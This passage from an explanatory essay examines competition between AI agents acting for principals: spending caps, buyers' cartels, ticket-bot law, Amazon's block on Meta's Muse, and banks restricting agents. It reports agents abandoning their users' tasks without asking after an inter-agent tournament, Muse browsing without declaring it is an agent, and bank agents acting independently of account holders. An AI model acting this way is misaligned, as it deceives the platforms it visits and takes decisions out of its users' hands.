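A principal can restrict its own agent without a redesign of the contest. A budget limits how much the agent spends on a prize, while narrow permissions and expiry dates limit what it keeps afterwards. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can pay with a card number that works only once, so it keeps no means of payment after a purchase. Users decide which apps it can reach, and can let it read their email without letting it send any. A separate agent called Sentinel must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet, and the user can inspect a full record of what Muse has done. But Muse also remembers personal details and stores logins, which it can use for later errands until the user removes them.

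Asking for approval before each purchase, as Muse does, takes time. A user who needs ten minutes to approve a booking can lose the table to someone whose agent can book immediately. Competition gives users a reason to drop a safeguard that would stop an agent from overstepping. They can keep most of its benefit by approving a narrow range of purchases in advance, such as any Friday table for two with a deposit of up to $50.

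Spending limits can be costly for a principal who adopts them alone. In the raffle between two agents for a $100 prize, suppose that a principal can limit the agent to $5 and that the rival knows about the limit. The principal's average gain is then:

| | Rival has no limit | Rival has a $5 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Principal sets no limit | $25 | $60 |
| Principal sets a $5 limit | $17 | $45 |

The principal gains more if its agent has no limit, whether or not the rival's agent has one. But if both agents have a limit, each principal gains $20 more than if neither does. Whoever runs the contest can secure this gain by applying the limit to everyone, as a ticket site does when it allows at most four tickets per customer.

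A looser limit costs much less. If only one agent is limited to spending $20, its principal's average gain falls by 28 cents, from $25 to $24.72. At least in a raffle, then, a person who dislikes an agent spending heavily can limit its spending somewhat at almost no cost. But where the highest spender always wins, a rival who knows the limit can win by spending one cent more.

A common spending cap can also raise total spending when rivals are unequal and the highest spender wins, as Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998). If one principal values the prize at $100 and the other at $25, together they spend about $16 on average, because the weaker one usually stays out. With a cap of $12, the stronger can no longer outbid the weaker, so both spend $12, for a total of $24, and each wins half the time.

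Who can impose a common rule depends on where the agents meet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent, as when a company's coding agents share a quota. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, as they might in a marketplace. In the third, the open internet, there is no central authority. The closer agents are to the third setting, the more their safety depends on shared frameworks and public infrastructure that no deploying organisation controls.

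Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk and where nobody can, but they make no policy recommendations. They also do not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, so their framework mostly excludes cases like two diners' agents trying to book the same table. Usually only the restaurant or its booking service can set a rule for both agents.

### Promises, payments and equal budgets

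Rivals who lack a rule-maker can try to agree among themselves. In the gym example, if the members agreed to leave the agents off, a member who alone broke the agreement would gain $17 instead of $5. A deposit can remove that $12 temptation. If cheaters are always caught and lose their deposits, a deposit of a little more than $12 is enough. If the chance of being caught is only one in four, the deposit has to exceed $48, more than twice what the place in the class is worth.

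Better monitoring would lower the deposit such agreements require. If software could read every agent's activity log and catch every breach, the deposit would fall back to just over $12. But the logs may contain budgets and private plans, so members would need to trust whoever ran the monitor. That person would also have to act on breaches, unlike the management in the vending-machine Arena, which ignored every complaint.

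AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* includes a counterargument to the fear that AI will worsen arms races. Racing is worthwhile only when rivals are somewhat unsure who will win, so better information about who is ahead can reduce racing. Tullock's formula supports this when rivals are unequal. A principal who values a prize at $40 should not compete with two others who value it at $100 each, but may do so if unaware of them. Information helps less when it reveals that rivals are evenly matched, since equal rivals spend the most.

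AI Impacts also gives an example in which better information does harm. If AI tools let shoppers compare prices perfectly, a firm may need the lowest price to survive, and may then treat its workers worse to save customers a little money.

Bargaining can give a resource to whoever wants it most, which neither a lottery nor a promise to hold back can do. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people with clear rights can settle conflicts by paying one another, provided that bargaining costs little. In everyday life, it usually costs too much to find everyone affected and negotiate with them. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that AI agents could lower these costs enough for people to bargain over many conflicts that they now leave to blunt rules or don't settle at all.

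The rivals who value a prize at $100 and $25 can both do better by making a deal. If the first pays the second $20 to stand aside, they gain $80 and $20, compared with $64 and $1 in the contest. Any payment between $1 and $36 leaves both better off.

Such payments could attract people who never wanted the prize. If an agent can earn $20 by withdrawing from a queue for a table, anyone with an agent has a reason to join the queue. Restaurants would need to decide who has a genuine claim before bargaining starts, which brings back the problem of verifying people. Bargaining also favours richer people and gives their agents a new reason to hold money. Krier's proposal still relies on the state to define people's rights and enforce their bargains.

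Tomašev and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, address the inequality in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They discuss markets in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of virtual currency and bids for scarce resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people auctioning an island's goods among themselves, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. Dworkin considered the result fair if nobody preferred another person's bundle to their own.

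Suppose two diners' agents each have 100 tokens to bid on a Friday table and a Saturday table. The agent whose diner prefers Friday can bid most of its tokens on that table and leave Saturday to the other agent. Losing bidders keep their tokens, and the tokens have no other use, so the agents learn which table each diner prefers without spending money or overloading the restaurant with requests.

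Equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, though. Everyone in Anthropic's Project Deal had $100, but people with the stronger model got better prices. An advantage can also build up over time. If tokens carry over from month to month, agents have a reason to hoard them, and if users can buy tokens with ordinary money, budgets soon become unequal. Tomašev and colleagues call a market *permeable* when it is connected to the human economy in this way, and they expect agent markets to become highly permeable unless people design them otherwise. An organiser could make tokens expire, but agents would then spend their last ones on tables their users barely want.

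### Telling a truce from a cartel

An agreement that leaves rivals with more money can be a useful truce or a buyers' cartel. If diners' agents agree to check a booking page once a minute, the agreement is a useful truce, because the restaurant fills the same table and has fewer requests to answer. If fans' agents agree never to offer more than $40 for a ticket, they have formed a cartel, because their savings come from the seller.

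Measuring what outsiders get before and after an agreement, such as the price of a drink, the number of tables filled or how well new employees do their jobs, shows whether the agreement helps or harms them. Some agreements have mixed effects, as when applicants save effort by no longer tailoring their letters but employers learn less about them. American competition law makes a roughly similar distinction. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as automatically illegal but judge most other agreements by their effects.

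Requiring agents to publish their agreements would help deter price-fixing, because sellers who published such an agreement would be giving the authorities evidence. Agents could still agree to check a restaurant's page less often, since that agreement works just as well when the restaurant knows about it. The requirement would not affect agents that keep prices high merely by watching one another's listings, because they have no agreement to publish.

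A truce between agents can fail a principal even if it harms no outsider. In the software experiment, some agents ended their fight with a tournament, and the losers abandoned their users' tasks without asking them. A user could authorise an agent beforehand to share a resource or draw lots for it, but require it to ask before giving up the task.

### Laws against ticket bots and resold tables

Lawmakers have tried to keep some automated buyers out of contests. Since 2016, the US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act has prohibited people from bypassing the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or keep online queues in order. It also bans anyone who took part in this, or should have known about it, from reselling tickets bought this way. The Act doesn't forbid automation itself, so a fan's agent may wait its turn and buy two tickets, but one that opens extra accounts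 to exceed the limit could break the law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first cases under the Act only in 2021. In August 2025 it sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, alleging that the company had used thousands of accounts to buy nearly 380,000 tickets in about a year. These included 273 tickets for one Taylor Swift concert, where the limit was six per customer. If the allegations are true, false identities mattered more than fast software, much as they would in a lottery that didn't check identities.

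A month later, the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they had knowingly let brokers exceed the limits and then profited from the resales. A seller that earns a fee on every sale and resale has a weak incentive to enforce its own limit.

New York's law on restaurant bookings, in force since early 2025, bars websites from listing or selling reservations without the restaurant's agreement. This reduces the profit from hoarding reservations, but it doesn't restrict a diner's own agent, which doesn't resell them. Resale has continued, and sought-after New York reservations were still selling for hundreds of dollars in 2026.

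### Amazon's block on Muse

A company can also exclude agents on its own. Amazon blocked Meta's AI agent Muse from its shop in September 2026, less than two weeks after Meta launched it. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon requires agents to identify themselves with a short text in their web requests, which Muse had not done. Amazon also objected that Muse could see customers' account pages and purchase histories. Amazon had asked Meta to exclude its shop voluntarily before blocking the agent, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Meta says Muse can use people's passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

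Loosemore (2026), in *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, describes a small test relevant to the first complaint. He had built a website for looking up British bin collection dates, with separate routes intended for software. When a friend in the United States asked Muse to find some dates on the site, Muse used the pages meant for people and did not declare that it was an agent. This was a single test, but the result matches what Amazon described.

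Amazon compares itself to a restaurant deciding whether a delivery app may take orders for it. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon's own tool for buying from other shops follows a similar rule by identifying itself and letting brands opt out.

Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake, because an agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the adverts. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, puts that revenue at $68.6 billion, nearly a tenth of Amazon's total. Meta and Amazon were still negotiating in late November, mainly over advertising and search results, and Amazon's chief executive said outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value".

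The block does little to restrain contests between agents. Most things on Amazon are not positional goods, so an agent that buys a kettle seldom deprives anyone else of one. The dispute is mainly about which company controls the customer's attention.

American law gives shops only partial support. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an agent that shops for its user. A judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon, but a federal appeals court overturned the order in August 2026, before it took effect. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine and Perplexity's servers only send it directions, so the court found that the user was probably the one accessing them. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so the same reasoning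 might not protect Meta.

The decision concerned computer-access laws, and shops can still sue over breaches of their terms of service, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). Amazon has since renewed its case. It accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

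If agents identified themselves, platforms could apply the same limit to all of them instead of banning them. In October 2026 Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service AI, announced a common standard for this, the Personal Agent Protocol or "Poppy". OpenAI, Visa and 33 others are helping to design it, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*. The article also reports that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic from AI.

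The first draft of Poppy lets customers choose between read-only and write access, with finer limits planned, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026). A gym member could not yet use it to let an agent make bookings but not cancel them. Identification also puts its first adopters at a disadvantage, because a platform can block or slow down an agent that declares itself, while one that passes for a person keeps its place in the queue.

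### The banks' limits

In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents log in to accounts with customers' passwords. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan and Citigroup still allow customers to share balances and similar data through approved services. Wells Fargo's new terms instead let customers use agents at their own risk and treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. This gives customers a reason to keep their agents from harming them, but not from harming others.

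An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all of the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record of what it did. Mills (2026) found in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* that many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions, and that some agents seemed to have acted independently. In one example reported by CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, an agent phoned a bank to complain without first asking the account holder.

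David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that most of these agents had their users' permission and that their activity was "in no way" a cyberattack. But he also suggested that banks could offer agents read-only access, and said that letting them act in an account required more caution. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports do not establish that many customers lost money. Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move clients' money each week, a tiny number for a firm of its size.

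Banks also have deposits to protect. Agents could move household savings from accounts that pay about 0.1% interest to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%, and National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. A household that moves its savings this way takes nothing from other households. Blocking these transfers protects banks from competing with one another for savings but doesn't reduce waste from contests between agents.

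Read-only access directly limits an agent's general resources, since an agent that cannot move money cannot use it to build up a reserve. Bank of America wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account. But agents can still spend through cards. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that JPMorgan blocks agents from using its cards, but that agents can use cards from several other large banks. Executives at other large banks consider it difficult or impossible to detect agents and block them.

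Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* describes banks that allow agents while the biggest banks restrict them. A strict bank may therefore lose customers to a permissive one, much as a principal who alone accepts a $5 limit is at a disadvantage against a rival without one.

A regulator could set the same conditions for every bank. The Monetary Authority of Singapore plans a "Know Your Agent" protocol that could let agents carry out transactions securely, according to *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* in The Business Times. For now, the authority's managing director advises people not to give agents their account details.
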